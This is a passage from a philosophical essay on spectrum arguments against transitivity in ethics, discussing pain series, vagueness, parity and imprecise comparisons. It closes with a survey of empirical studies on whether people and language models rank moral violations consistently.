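It seems undeniable that, for some multiple, the first gamble is better. But suppose, with invented numbers, that n years of a pain have a badness of 100 × n/(n + 1) and that the candy bar is worth 0.001. After a million years of pain, all further years together add at most 0.0001 to the badness. The second gamble is then better, even if tails means a trillion times a million years of suffering. Using the invented formula to evaluate gambles would give similar results for populations. Broome can avoid this objection because he assumes only an order of populations, which doesn't by itself determine how to gamble.

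On the other view, duration always matters, but a slight difference in intensity can outweigh any difference in duration. Pummer regards this as fanaticism about slight differences.

He also describes a series that replaces one pain with a slightly milder one a hundredth at a time. The first exchange replaces a hundred years of torture with ninety-nine years of the same torture plus a thousand years, or as many as you like, of a barely milder pain. The second leaves ninety-eight years of the torture and an even longer period of the milder pain. After a hundred exchanges, none of the original torture is left. Anyone who denies the trade-off has to say that at least one exchange doesn't make things worse, although it removes only one year of torture and adds any number of years of something almost as bad. Because the added period can be as long as we like in each exchange, this series is stronger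 evidence for the trade-off than the original, where we have to judge the whole replacement at once.

A defender of a sharp ranking might answer that we can't expect to see the line. Broome describes a row of coins, each heavier than the next by too little for even the best scales to detect, although the first is detectably heavier than the last. One coin is the last that weighs more than the average, and there is a definite fact about which one it is, though nobody can identify it. This is a good reply to someone who rejects the line because we can't locate it. It doesn't answer Pummer, because hardly anything depends on which of two neighbouring coins is above the average, whereas in the pain series a difference just as slight has to outweigh any number of years.

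A better reply is that the number of people required grows without limit as quality approaches the line at 50, so an easy trade never suddenly becomes impossible. By the invented formula, a population at 51 needs more than 50 billion people to be better than one billion people at 100. At 50.1 it needs more than 500 billion, and at 50.01 more than five trillion. At 50 no number is enough. Someone who already demands trillions of extra people for a small loss of quality shouldn't be shocked that a slightly larger loss is too much. But the reply works best when levels can be as close together as we like. If they are just far enough apart for people to tell the difference, there is still some neighbouring pair where a finite number of people is enough at the higher level and no number is enough at the lower one.

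### When the reward is fixed

The objection depends on the reward for each step being unlimited, so it doesn't apply to a chain in which every step offers the same fixed reward. In their paper on the similarity shortcut, Voorhoeve and Binmore discuss a puzzle of this kind by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A woman they call Alice wears a machine that gives her a constant electric current. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up one notch and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it back. The notches are so close together that she can't feel the difference between one and the next. At 1,000 the pain is so excruciating that she would return all $10 million to be back at 0.

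Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that this description contradicts itself. If each notch felt exactly like the one before, then notch 1,000 would feel like notch 0. So some turn of the dial must make a difference, even if it only changes how often she feels discomfort. She might feel slightly uncomfortable 18% of the time at notch 10 and 19% at notch 11.

In a revised version of the puzzle, each turn makes things slightly worse at most, and the $10,000 payment still looks like more than enough to make up for it. Voorhoeve and Binmore think Alice should then revise at least one of her judgements about neighbouring notches. An invented example shows how little she gives up by doing so. Suppose she would pay $40 to avoid the discomfort that the first turn adds, $80 for the second, $120 for the third, and so on. She would pay exactly $10,000 to avoid the discomfort added by the 250th turn, and more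 than that for each later turn. If she went to 1,000, she would have ten million dollars and about twenty million dollars' worth of discomfort.

Under a complete and precise ranking, Alice should therefore stop at around 250, and nobody would call her hypersensitive for that. She isn't claiming that no sum of money could make up for one more notch. Many chains of small steps in ordinary life are like hers. Each step brings a limited benefit and a small harm, and we can resist the chain by adding up the harms. Temkin's series is harder to resist because the person who proposes it can make each pain last as long as necessary.

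### Rejecting the trade-off outright

A transitive ranking that avoids the endpoint must reject the trade-off claim somewhere. Andersson (2026), in *A radical rejection of spectrum arguments*, distinguishes conservative rejections from radical ones. On a conservative rejection, some neighbours in the series are on a par or incomparable.

A radical rejection allows one pain only to be better than, worse than or equally good as another, and it seems to depart further from our intuitions than a rejection that allows other relations. Someone who denies that any duration of a slightly milder pain is worse than a year of the other can't say that the two are equally good at some duration, because the milder pain would then be worse if it lasted a little longer. So they have to say that every duration of the milder pain is better, even a million or a trillion years.

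Andersson argues that the radical rejection is nevertheless the more plausible of the two, because parity and incomparability don't give a satisfying response to spectrum arguments. He had previously defended transitivity, arguing in *Spectrum Arguments, Indeterminacy, and Value Superiority* (2022) that rejecting one of the other beliefs in Temkin's puzzle is at least as intuitive as rejecting it.

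Pummer also thinks the conservative option gains little. He finds it only slightly less implausible to say that the two pains are on a par, however much longer one of them lasts, than to say that the milder one is better. But he doesn't recommend the radical rejection. He thinks that anyone who keeps transitivity must accept one of several "dreadfully counterintuitive" positions, and he leaves open which one.

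## Can vagueness or incomparability stop the chain?

Many philosophers want to stop the pain series without accepting the sharp break that a precise ranking requires. On their view, some of the steps aren't improvements, but none of those steps is plainly a mistake. One version of this idea starts from a much older puzzle.

### The paradox of the heap

Ten billion grains of sand can make a heap, and it seems that a heap with one grain removed is still a heap. If so, we can keep removing grains until we must say that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, and it arises for many ordinary words. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, imagines a line of 1,000 people in which the first is 2.5 metres tall and each person after that is a millimetre shorter than the one before. If a millimetre can't make the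 difference between tall and not tall, the last person, at about 1.5 metres, is tall.

Hardly anyone accepts such conclusions. The usual explanation is that "heap" and "tall" are vague. They have borderline cases, and the claim that one small step never matters fails somewhere among them. Philosophers still disagree about how it fails, but people don't stop using the word "heap" because of the paradox. If spectrum arguments are puzzles of the same kind, they give us no reason to abandon transitivity.

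Spectrum arguments seem to differ in form from sorites arguments. Parfit objected that each step in a sorites supposedly makes no difference, while each step in his argument supposedly makes things better. A standard sorites also changes only one thing, such as the number of grains, while a spectrum argument changes two. Temkin adds that a spectrum argument moves in the opposite direction from a sorites. Removing grains makes a pile less heap-like, so it is no surprise that it stops being a heap. A spectrum argument is more like adding grains and ending up without a heap.

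These differences mostly disappear if we compare every item with the same starting point, as in the proof that compares every pain with two years of torture. Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, does the same for the repugnant conclusion. At each step, he asks whether some number of people at that quality of life would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Only the quality changes between steps, and a slight drop in it supposedly makes no difference to the answer. Thomas builds a similar sorites from a series of pleasures. He thinks every spectrum argument gives rise to a sorites, and takes this as strong evidence that vagueness is to blame.

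### A case where vagueness is to blame

Thomas also constructs a spectrum argument that vagueness clearly explains. He says one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. This relation is transitive. The table shows four consecutive pleasures from a longer series, with invented numbers. Each pleasure is slightly less intense than the one before and lasts three times as long. Suppose for now that a pleasure is ecstatic if its intensity is at least 20.

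| Intensity | Hours | Intensity × hours | Ecstatic hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| 19 | 9 | 171 | 0 |
| 18 | 27 | 486 | 0 |

The pleasure at 20 is better than the one at 21. The pleasure at 18 is better than the one at 19, since neither is ecstatic and the milder one contains more pleasure in total. But the pleasure at 19 isn't better than the one at 20, because it contains no ecstasy. The chain breaks only at this step, and a barely noticeable pleasure is never better than an ecstatic one, however long it lasts.

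But nobody thinks ecstasy begins at exactly 20. We could just as reasonably draw the line at 19 or 21, so the chain doesn't definitely break at any particular step. Each step looks fine on its own, and together they seem to prove that enough barely noticeable pleasure outdoes ecstasy. Although this argument involves two dimensions and each pleasure supposedly outdoes the one before, its mistake is the same as in the paradox of the heap. So the formal differences that Parfit and Temkin pointed out don't rule out vagueness as the explanation for some spectrum arguments.

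Thomas illustrates the mistake with supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness on which a statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise indeterminate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a series has 26 pleasures and that there are 25 equally reasonable places to draw the line, one between each pair of neighbours. The claim that a pleasure outdoes its predecessor is then true on at least 24 of the 25 ways of drawing the line, or 96%. Thomas calls such claims "nearly true", which helps to explain why we accept them. If we combine four steps, the conclusion is true on 84% of the ways. If we combine all 25, it is true on none. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington has emphasized that we can safely reason from a few nearly true premises, but not from many.

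"Better than" may work in the same way. If it is vague how much intensity counts against duration, every step in the pain series could be nearly true even though the last item is definitely not worse than the first. This also answers Temkin's point about direction, because the argument can fail without any item being definitely better than its predecessor. Later items in the series are worse than the torture on fewer and fewer reasonable ways of making "worse" precise, and eventually on none.

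Thomas claims that no general objection rules out this account of spectrum arguments, and that it has the advantage of relying on something we have to explain anyway. He doesn't claim that it is the right account of every spectrum argument.

### Is "better" like "heap"?

Pummer accepts that the two arguments may have the same form but denies that they must therefore have the same solution. For sand of a given shape, being a heap just consists in having enough grains. When we can't say whether a small pile is a heap, "heap" and "not a heap" are two ways of describing the same situation. If someone drew the line at 5,000 grains, we would find the choice arbitrary, but we wouldn't find it deeply puzzling that 5,000 grains made a heap and 4,999 didn't.

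Consciousness seems different. If a doctor anaesthetizes a patient very gradually, it may be hard to say when the patient loses consciousness, but it seems that at every moment the patient is either experiencing something or not. Pummer thinks "better" is like "conscious" in this way. If we ask whether some number of people at a certain quality of life would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives, yes and no describe two different ways things could be. He allows that it may be indeterminate which answer is right, just as it may be indeterminate today whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow. But this indeterminacy is stranger than the kind we find in heaps, and we can't remove it by deciding how to use a word.

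How much this objection matters depends on what one thinks moral facts are like. Someone who thinks "better" only expresses how we weigh things may see no deep difference between "better" and "heap". Thomas cites Miriam Schoenfield's argument that if there are robust moral facts, moral vagueness must be in the world and not just in our words, which many philosophers find hard to accept. He replies that moral vagueness seems commonplace whatever we say about spectrum arguments.

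Pummer's objection about hypersensitivity is harder to answer. On the supervaluationist account, every way of making "better" precise draws a sharp line between two neighbouring pains, so there is definitely a line, though it is indeterminate where. Pummer compares this with the claim that, of a hundred worlds exactly alike in their natural facts, ninety-nine are very good and one isn't good at all. That claim is no more believable if we add that it is indeterminate which world isn't good. A sharp line for heaps is less troubling because the piles on either side of it are almost equally heap-like. Vagueness therefore explains why we can't find the break in the pain series, but it doesn't explain why so slight a difference should matter so much.

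### Imprecise comparisons

Parfit thought the imprecision was in the values themselves, and would remain even if our concepts were perfectly clear and we knew all the facts. It makes sense to ask whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, since Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists. But it would be absurd to suppose that they were precisely equal. Parfit would call them imprecisely equal, meaning that neither was greater but they weren't exactly equal.

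Unlike exact equality, imprecise equality isn't transitive. In Parfit's example, your life as a fairly successful writer might not be worse than your life as a doctor, which might not be worse than your life as a slightly more successful writer. Yet your life as the less successful writer is worse than your life as the more successful one. So "not worse than" isn't transitive, even though "better than" is.

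Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, describe a short series that shows how this blocks a spectrum argument. The people in the first population spend their lives listening to Bach. The next population is larger but listens to Strauss, an even larger one listens to the saxophonist Kenny G, and a huge one listens to the local army band. If each population were better than the one before, then by transitivity the army band population would be better than the Bach population. But if neighbouring populations are only imprecisely equal, transitivity does not give this result, and we can consistently say that the Bach population is better.

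The philosopher Toby Handfield has shown that one unsettled step is not enough to stop the chain. Suppose only the step from Strauss to Kenny G is unsettled. Then Strauss is better than Bach, and the army band is better than Kenny G. If Bach is better than the army band, then by transitivity Strauss is better than Kenny G, so that step is not unsettled. If the step from Kenny G to the army band is also unsettled, this inference fails, and all the judgements are consistent.

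Parfit went further and suggested that no gain in numbers would outweigh even a slight loss of quality. Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that this is unnecessarily radical, because Parfit needed only enough unsettled steps to break the chain. His suggestion would mean that millions of extra people with excellent lives couldn't make up for one less second of pleasure in each life.

Another problem is that people tend to make the same judgement at each step in a spectrum argument. When we compare Einstein with Bach, by contrast, we feel torn or have no idea, and different people may give different answers. Hájek and Rabinowicz ask why, if neighbouring populations are imprecisely equal, we always mistake the larger one for the better one and never for the worse one.

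### Parity

Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that some neighbours in the series are on a par. She illustrates parity by comparing two New York neighbourhoods, Soho and the Upper West Side, as places to live. Neither is better, but they aren't equally good. If they were equally good, one extra coffee bar would make the Upper West Side better than Soho, and it wouldn't. Yet they are comparable, and both are better places to live than some other parts of the city.

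She also gives a numerical example. A population of 1,000 people at quality 99 is worse than one of 1,000 people at quality 100. Suppose we keep adding people to the first population. If two comparable things had to be equally good unless one was better, the two populations might be equally good when the first reached, say, 1,500 people, and the first would then be better at 1,501. Chang says that the two could instead be on a par at both sizes. The extra people would have made up for the lost quality, because the first population would no longer be worse, but they wouldn't have made it better.

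Parity isn't transitive, so it can break a chain of improvements. In the music series, Strauss might be better than Bach, while Kenny G is on a par with Strauss and the army band is on a par with Kenny G. It doesn't follow that the army band is better than Bach or even on a par with it. Chang expects a finely graded series to contain a zone of steps between items that are on a par, because it is hard to believe that one step could differ so much from its neighbours.

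Chang argues that these neighbours are comparable. She compares a population P with a population Q that is larger but slightly worse off, and adds a third population, R, that is as large as Q and as well off as P. R is better than P, so R and P are comparable. R differs from Q only slightly in quality, and she claims that such a small difference in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable. She concludes that P and Q are comparable too. But sorites arguments go wrong by assuming that a small difference can't matter, so anyone who suspects that "comparable" is vague has reason to doubt her claim.

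According to Chang, only parity preserves the intuition behind spectrum arguments, that a large gain in quantity can make up for a small loss of quality. This is true if "make up for" means that the result is comparable with what we had before and no worse. But Temkin's audiences judged the longer, slightly milder pain to be worse, not merely no better. Thomas makes the related objection that if two neighbours are merely on a par, we still need to know why we are tempted to rank them in one direction and not the other.

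### Almost better

Hájek and Rabinowicz try to answer this question with an account on which one thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it. We can often reasonably weigh the relevant considerations in more than one way, so several rankings are permissible. One item is better than another only if every permissible ranking puts it higher. If the rankings disagree, the items are "incommensurable", a term that here covers both parity and incomparability.

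The disagreement among permissible rankings can be large or small. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that it is very hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, a little easier with Einstein and Chopin, easier again with Einstein and Schumann, and obvious with Einstein and Salieri. If nearly all permissible rankings put one item above another, the first is "almost better", which we can easily mistake for "better".

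Suppose there are three permissible rankings of the first three populations in the music series, and they all have equal weight.

| Place | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Kenny G | Strauss | Bach |
| Second | Strauss | Bach | Kenny G |
| Third | Bach | Kenny G | Strauss |

All three rankings place larger populations higher until the music becomes muzak, but they differ on when that happens. On ranking 1, Kenny G still counts as music. On ranking 2, he is muzak. On ranking 3, even Strauss is muzak. Each ranking is transitive, but Strauss is above Bach in two of the three, Kenny G is above Strauss in two, and Bach is above Kenny G in two. If two-thirds is enough for "almost better", that relation is cyclic. This is the Condorcet cycle, which also underlies Muñoz's comparison of the three philosophers. "Better than" is not cyclic here, because it requires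 one option to be above the other in every ranking.

We can now add the army band directly below Bach in each ranking. The army band is above Kenny G in rankings 2 and 3, so it is almost better than Kenny G. But it is below Bach in all three rankings, so three steps that are each almost an improvement have led to something simply worse.

Two-thirds is a low bar for "almost", but Hájek and Rabinowicz show that the share of rankings that agree rises in longer series. With 26 items and 25 rankings built on the same pattern, each item is above its predecessor in 24 rankings, while the first item is above the last in all 25. However, if "almost better" means that the disagreeing rankings have no weight, the relation becomes transitive and the paradox returns.

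These are the same proportions as in the ecstasy example. Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that a supporter of vagueness could use their model by treating the rankings as different ways of making "better" precise. They prefer their own interpretation because they think people can permissibly give different weights to the quality and number of lives.

Thomas, who discussed the proposal before its publication, replied that it depends on a particular theory of parity. Some philosophers, including Broome, doubt that parity exists, whereas nobody doubts that vagueness does. Thomas also thinks that the sorites he finds in every spectrum argument points to vagueness. These are reasons to prefer the simpler theory based on vagueness, but they don't show that the model fails.

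The lines between music and muzak are a more serious problem. Pummer's proof implies that any complete and transitive ranking that puts the first population above the last needs a threshold of this kind. Hájek and Rabinowicz accept this. They allow that a ranking with gaps could avoid a threshold, but suspect that thresholds would return when we tried to explain the gaps. So Pummer's objection to sharp rankings applies to every ranking in the table, and on this view all reasonable people are hypersensitive, though at different points in the series.

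### However long it lasts

Handfield and Rabinowicz point out a drawback these proposals share. Suppose a step is unsettled, but the milder pain would be worse if it lasted long enough. Whoever constructs the series can then make it last that long, which settles the step. If this could be done at every step, transitivity would imply that a long enough hangnail pain is worse than torture. So to avoid this conclusion, at least one comparison must remain unsettled however long the milder pain lasts. They call this radical incommensurability, or radical indeterminacy if vagueness is the explanation.

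For example, we might have to say that a thousand years of pain at intensity 15 can't be ranked against any very long period at intensity 14. Then not even a trillion years at 14 would be worse, although a trillion years of almost the same pain seems plainly worse than a thousand.

In everyday examples of incommensurability, a large enough improvement settles the comparison. Chang mentions a mediocre musician and a mediocre physicist, whose creativity many people would find hard to compare. If the physicist improved to Einstein's level, he would clearly be the more creative. These examples show that a small improvement can fail to settle a comparison, but they give us no reason to believe that an unlimited increase could also fail.

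The idea that the longer pain is almost worse softens this implication but doesn't remove it. In the music series, adding more Strauss listeners never changes the ranking on which Strauss counts as muzak.

This problem doesn't arise when the gain at each step is fixed. Chang describes a series that starts with 1,000 people who have upper-class lives. Each step adds one person and slightly lowers everyone's quality of life, until about 1,050 people have lower-class lives. Parity can break this chain without having to persist for ever larger gains, because each step adds only one person. But a precise ranking can handle this case too, by adding up the small losses as Alice could with her dial.

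### Choosing at an unsettled step

If it is indeterminate which of two options is better, Chang thinks we may settle the matter arbitrarily. A mapmaker deciding whether a clump of rock belongs to Mount Kilimanjaro may toss a coin if there is no fact about where the mountain ends. But Chang doesn't think a god choosing which of two populations to create should toss a coin. The question of which population was better would still be open afterwards. She takes this as evidence that the step isn't indeterminate.

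A supporter of vagueness needn't recommend a coin toss, however. Thomas suggests we might be highly confident in a claim that is nearly true, or act as if we believed it with high probability. Someone who faces a single step could then treat it as an improvement, but they shouldn't carry the same confidence from one step to the next. In the invented example with 25 places to draw the line, the conclusion was true for 96% of those places after one step but only 60% after ten.

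On the views of Parfit and Chang, neither option is worse at an unsettled step, so a person may choose either. A fairly successful writer could become a doctor, and then a slightly less successful writer, without either change being for the worse. But they would end up with a worse life than the one they started with. They can avoid this by remembering what they have given up and refusing any option that is worse than one they previously had.

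Chang says that if two options are incomparable, we can only pick one arbitrarily, because no justification is possible. She thinks we can still choose rationally between options that are on a par, an idea she has also applied to the design of AI systems.

If a step is only almost an improvement, either preference is permissible, but following the majority of rankings at each step is dangerous. In the music series, it would lead someone to exchange Bach for Strauss, Strauss for Kenny G, and Kenny G for the army band, which is below Bach on every ranking. Someone who followed ranking 2 throughout would exchange Bach for Strauss and then stop.

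## Do people and language models rank moral cases consistently?

Philosophers usually take the step judgements in a spectrum argument as given and ask whether they can all be true. But people sometimes judge the same pair differently when asked again, and so do language models. Psychologists and economists have recently begun to measure whether the moral choices of people and models fit any ranking.

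### Telling a cycle from a slip

Suppose someone judges X worse than Y on Monday, Y worse than Z on Tuesday, and Z worse than X on Wednesday. They may really think that "worse than" runs in a circle, or they may have slipped on one of the three days. Researchers therefore estimate how often a person gives each answer, and compare these probabilities with three descriptions of someone whose judgements are transitive:

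- A noisy single ranking: the person has one ranking and follows it at least half the time on every pair.
- A decisive single ranking: the person has one ranking and nearly always follows it, for instance nine times in ten.
- A mixture of rankings: the person has several rankings, each of them transitive, and draws on one or another from judgement to judgement.

A person's judgments can fit a mixture of rankings without fitting any single ranking. Someone who picked at random each time from Hájek and Rabinowicz's three rankings of composers would produce the cycle of Bach, Strauss and Kenny G, with a two-thirds majority at each step, and no single ranking matches these majorities. Conversely, someone who always judges X worse than Y and Y worse than Z, but is evenly split on X and Z, fits the noisy ranking X, Y, Z. No mixture fits these judgments, because every ranking that has X worse than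 Y and Y worse than Z also has X worse than Z.

### Twenty-eight people

In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) applied these descriptions to the choices of 28 people who compared moral violations in pairs. The violations came from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, such as fairness, loyalty and care for others. Everyone's choices fitted both a noisy single ranking and a mixture of rankings. The single ranking did poorly when only small error rates were allowed, and the mixture came out best in a statistical comparison. Most people treated physical harm as the worst kind of violation and disloyalty as the least bad.

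These results give no sign that people's moral judgements form cycles. They are much weaker evidence that people have firm rankings, because someone who decided every pair by tossing a fair coin would also fit the two descriptions that everyone fitted.

This much noise could matter for spectrum arguments, whose steps are small by design. *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a post about Temkin's book on the blog Overcoming Bias, compares moral intuition to reports of alien spaceships. If one sky-watcher in a million reports a spaceship by mistake, the reports can't reveal whether one in a billion really sees one. Likewise, if moral intuition is very noisy, it can't reveal fine or unusual moral detail. This objection is stronger against series in which people hesitate at each step than against the pain series, since Temkin's audiences were nearly unanimous about the step he asked them to judge.

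### The same actions, asked about differently

People's judgements also depend on how a question is put. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 719 people in all for *Moral preference reversals*. They compared killing one person directly to save many people with killing one person through an intervening mechanism to save only a few.

*Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), an earlier conference version, reports numbers from a slightly different set of studies. In one, 305 people rated how right the actions were, with higher numbers meaning more right. Those who saw only one kind of action gave direct killing to save 100 people an average of 0.13, and indirect killing to save five an average of 1.32. Those who saw both on the same page gave them 0.59 and 0.50. The order flipped by only 0.09, so the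 clearer finding is that a large gap disappeared once people could compare the numbers of lives saved.

The differences were larger when the task changed. Some participants chose which of the two actions was more right. Others did a matching task, filling in a missing number so that the two actions were equally right. If someone answers that direct killing would have to save 30 people to be as right as indirect killing that saves five, this implies that direct killing to save 100 is more right than that indirect killing. By this measure, participants favoured direct killing in 92% of the pairs in the matching task, but in only 60% when they chose. The result also held for 134 students who did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, where the figures were 86% for matching and 53% for choosing or rating.

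Judgments about medical treatments show a similar pattern. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked 500 people across three studies about pairs of treatments, one more effective and the other better for patients' quality of life. Participants prioritized effectiveness more often when matching treatments than when choosing between them or rating them. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, studied the attraction effect, in which people become more likely to choose an option when a similar but clearly inferior one is added. They found such effects in ethical choices too, and traced part of the variation to differences in how individuals rank the options' features. These effects violate the principle that adding a third option doesn't change which of two is better.

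These reversals are consistent with the result for the 28 people, because Regenwetter and colleagues asked one kind of question throughout, while Landy and colleagues changed the question. For example, a hypothetical person might rank three acts X, Y, Z when choosing between them, and Y, X, Z when matching numbers. Each ranking is transitive, so a test using only one task would find no inconsistency. But someone who combined the verdicts on X and Y from both tasks would conclude that X is worse than Y and that Y is worse than X.

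Pummer's premise that some duration of a slightly milder pain would be worse invites people to supply a number, as matching does. Comparing the endpoints, two years of torture and ages of hangnail pain, instead requires a choice between two given options. If matching draws attention to numbers in questions about pain as it does in questions about killing, this difference in format may lead people to give duration more weight when they judge the steps than when they compare the endpoints. Nobody seems to have tested this.

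### Five language models

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave a similar test to five language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. They used one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of violation: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, restriction of liberty, disrespect for authority, disloyalty, and offences against sanctity. People had already rated how wrong each described act was. The researchers sorted the descriptions into six blocks, from most to least severe, with one violation of each kind per block. The most severe block includes a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike, and the US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

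Seven violations make 21 pairs. For each pair, the researchers asked the model which situation was morally worse and told it to answer only "1" or "2". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and then picks one. The researchers read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly, so they didn't need to repeat the question, as one must with people. They asked about every pair in both orders, so the six blocks gave 12 choice sets for each model and 60 across all models.

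The table shows how many of its 12 sets fitted each description, with nine times in ten as the threshold for a decisive ranking.

| Model | Noisy single ranking | Decisive single ranking | Mixture of rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Thirty-six rankings out of 60 is far more than chance would produce, because only one in 416 of the roughly two million possible patterns of answers to 21 pairs forms a ranking. So the models' answers usually had some structure, though only GPT-5.2 often followed a ranking decisively.

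But the structure often depended on which situation came first. When the researchers reversed the order within each pair, the result changed in 26 of 30 blocks, though some changes were small. In GPT-5.2's most severe block, for example, only authority and sanctity swapped places. In two of the four unchanged blocks, the model made the same intransitive choices both times. The other two, both from GPT-5.2, produced the same ranking in both orders.

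Other changes were drastic. In Llama 4's fifth block, the ranking from most to least wrong was sanctity, physical harm, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional harm, loyalty. After the reversal it was loyalty, authority, emotional harm, fairness, liberty, physical harm, sanctity. Every pair switched order except authority and emotional harm.

A preference for a position on the page could produce a pattern like this. Suppose a model always answers "1", and the researchers happen to arrange the pairs so that Situation 1 is always the violation that comes earlier in some fixed list. The model's choices would then form a perfectly transitive and decisive ranking that matches the list, even though they had nothing to do with morality. Swapping the two situations in every pair would reverse the ranking. Wasson and colleagues therefore treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing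 moral values.

Grok's only decisive ranking shows why this caution is needed. In the most severe block, with the order reversed, Grok ranked the ambassador's joke as the worst of the seven violations and a man who stops his wife from leaving home or seeing other people as the least wrong. It ranked the boy who traps cats second least wrong. The people who had rated these descriptions thought the ambassador's joke was the least wrong.

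People are also sensitive to the order of cases. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023), for example, examines order effects in dilemmas with little emotional force. Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether language models are more sensitive than people to such details of presentation.

### A ranking that appears only on average

Researchers who study the values of language models often average the answers to many questions. Wasson and colleagues likewise averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair. The averages for four of the five models fitted both a noisy single ranking and a mixture of rankings. These four models' rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm first and disloyalty last, as they were for most people in the earlier study. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 separate sets of probabilities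 did.

An invented example with three violations shows how this can happen.

| Probability of judging | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cruelty worse than cheating | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| cheating worse than disloyalty | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| cruelty worse than disloyalty | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

In set 1, cruelty is usually judged worse than cheating, cheating worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than cruelty. Set 2 has the reverse cycle. In the averages of the two sets, cruelty ranks first, cheating second and disloyalty third, an order found in neither set. Averaging can also produce a cycle from two sets that each fit a single ranking. But if every set fits a mixture of rankings, the average always does too.

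Wasson and colleagues call the tidy result an aggregation artefact and write that the averaged rankings matched none of the separate ones. No separate ranking matched the average for Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok, but in the paper's detailed results, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is exactly the one it produced in its fourth block, in both orders.

The average ranking may also not be entirely an artefact. Averaging over both orders is a standard way to cancel a preference for one position, so it may uncover a tendency that position effects had hidden. Four models from different companies would be unlikely to agree so closely if their averages reflected only noise. Severity might explain the agreement, since people rated the physical harm in every block as more wrong than the disloyalty. Because the researchers averaged over orders and blocks together, their result can't show how much each kind of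 averaging contributed. In either case, the average ranking is a poor guide to how a model will answer about a particular pair, and a chain of small steps consists of such answers.

### What the comparison can't settle

The test was stricter for language models than for people, so the models' failures and people's passes are not directly comparable. Researchers can only estimate a person's probabilities from repeated choices, so they have to allow for sampling error. The models' probabilities were exact, so even a tiny violation could count as a failure. Suppose a judge chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each 51% of the time. A model with these probabilities fails the test for a single ranking, but an experiment of ordinary length could not distinguish a person with the same probabilities from someone whose choices fit a single ranking.

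Wasson and colleagues took the answer from the first piece of text each model would produce, with any reasoning mode switched off. Earlier studies found that models can reach different conclusions when they elaborate first, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before answering. The researchers also had to leave out Anthropic's Claude because they couldn't get the probabilities they needed from it. They queried the five models between January and April 2026, and newer models have since superseded them. The researchers relied on people's classification of the violations and didn't check whether the models would classify them the same way.

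Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different method. In October 2024, he asked 39 models how far they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. He then repeated the survey 160 times with restrictions that forced trade-offs between the answers. In some rounds, points of agreement with one statement counted double, and the total across all five had to be 12. In other rounds, the total counted points of disagreement instead of agreement for some or all of the statements. The model had to choose one of 100 randomly selected combinations of answers that met the restriction.

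Economists use such data to test whether a shopper's purchases reveal stable preferences. If a model picks combination A when B costs less, and later picks B when A costs less, no stable preference explains both choices. Seror scored each model's consistency and compared it with 1,000 simulated runs of random choices from the same options. Seven of the 39 models outscored at least 95% of the random runs, and two of these outscored more than 99%.

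About two models would pass the 95% test by chance, so seven passes is a real result. But the test is a low bar, and most of the models failed it. Seror acknowledges that even the models that passed were not fully consistent and that their absolute scores were low. He attributes some of this to his design, since a model couldn't give its preferred answer if it wasn't among the 100 options. Some models picked "Option 1" every time, and one of Mistral's models produced a note that its choice was random.

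Both studies find some order in the moral choices of some models, but neither finds the reliable pairwise verdicts that a long chain would need. Neither study tests a spectrum argument. Wasson and colleagues compared seven kinds of violation, as Regenwetter and colleagues did, and Seror studied trade-offs among five moral opinions. A judge's ability to rank cruelty, cheating and disloyalty is weak evidence about whether the same judge would accept twenty-five small steps from torture to a hangnail.

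### Has anyone tested a whole spectrum?

No published experiment appears to have taken people or language models through a long series of small changes and compared the result with a direct judgment of the first and last cases. Temkin polled audiences about one step and one pair of extremes. The closest evidence comes from studies of how people judge populations.

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 people. In one, 356 people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some happy and the rest unhappy, and stated what share had to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. The happiness scale ran from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to 100, the best bliss imaginable, and a person at 1 or −1 was only mildly happy or unhappy. The last column below adds the share at which total utilitarianism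 would be indifferent.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average answer | Total view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
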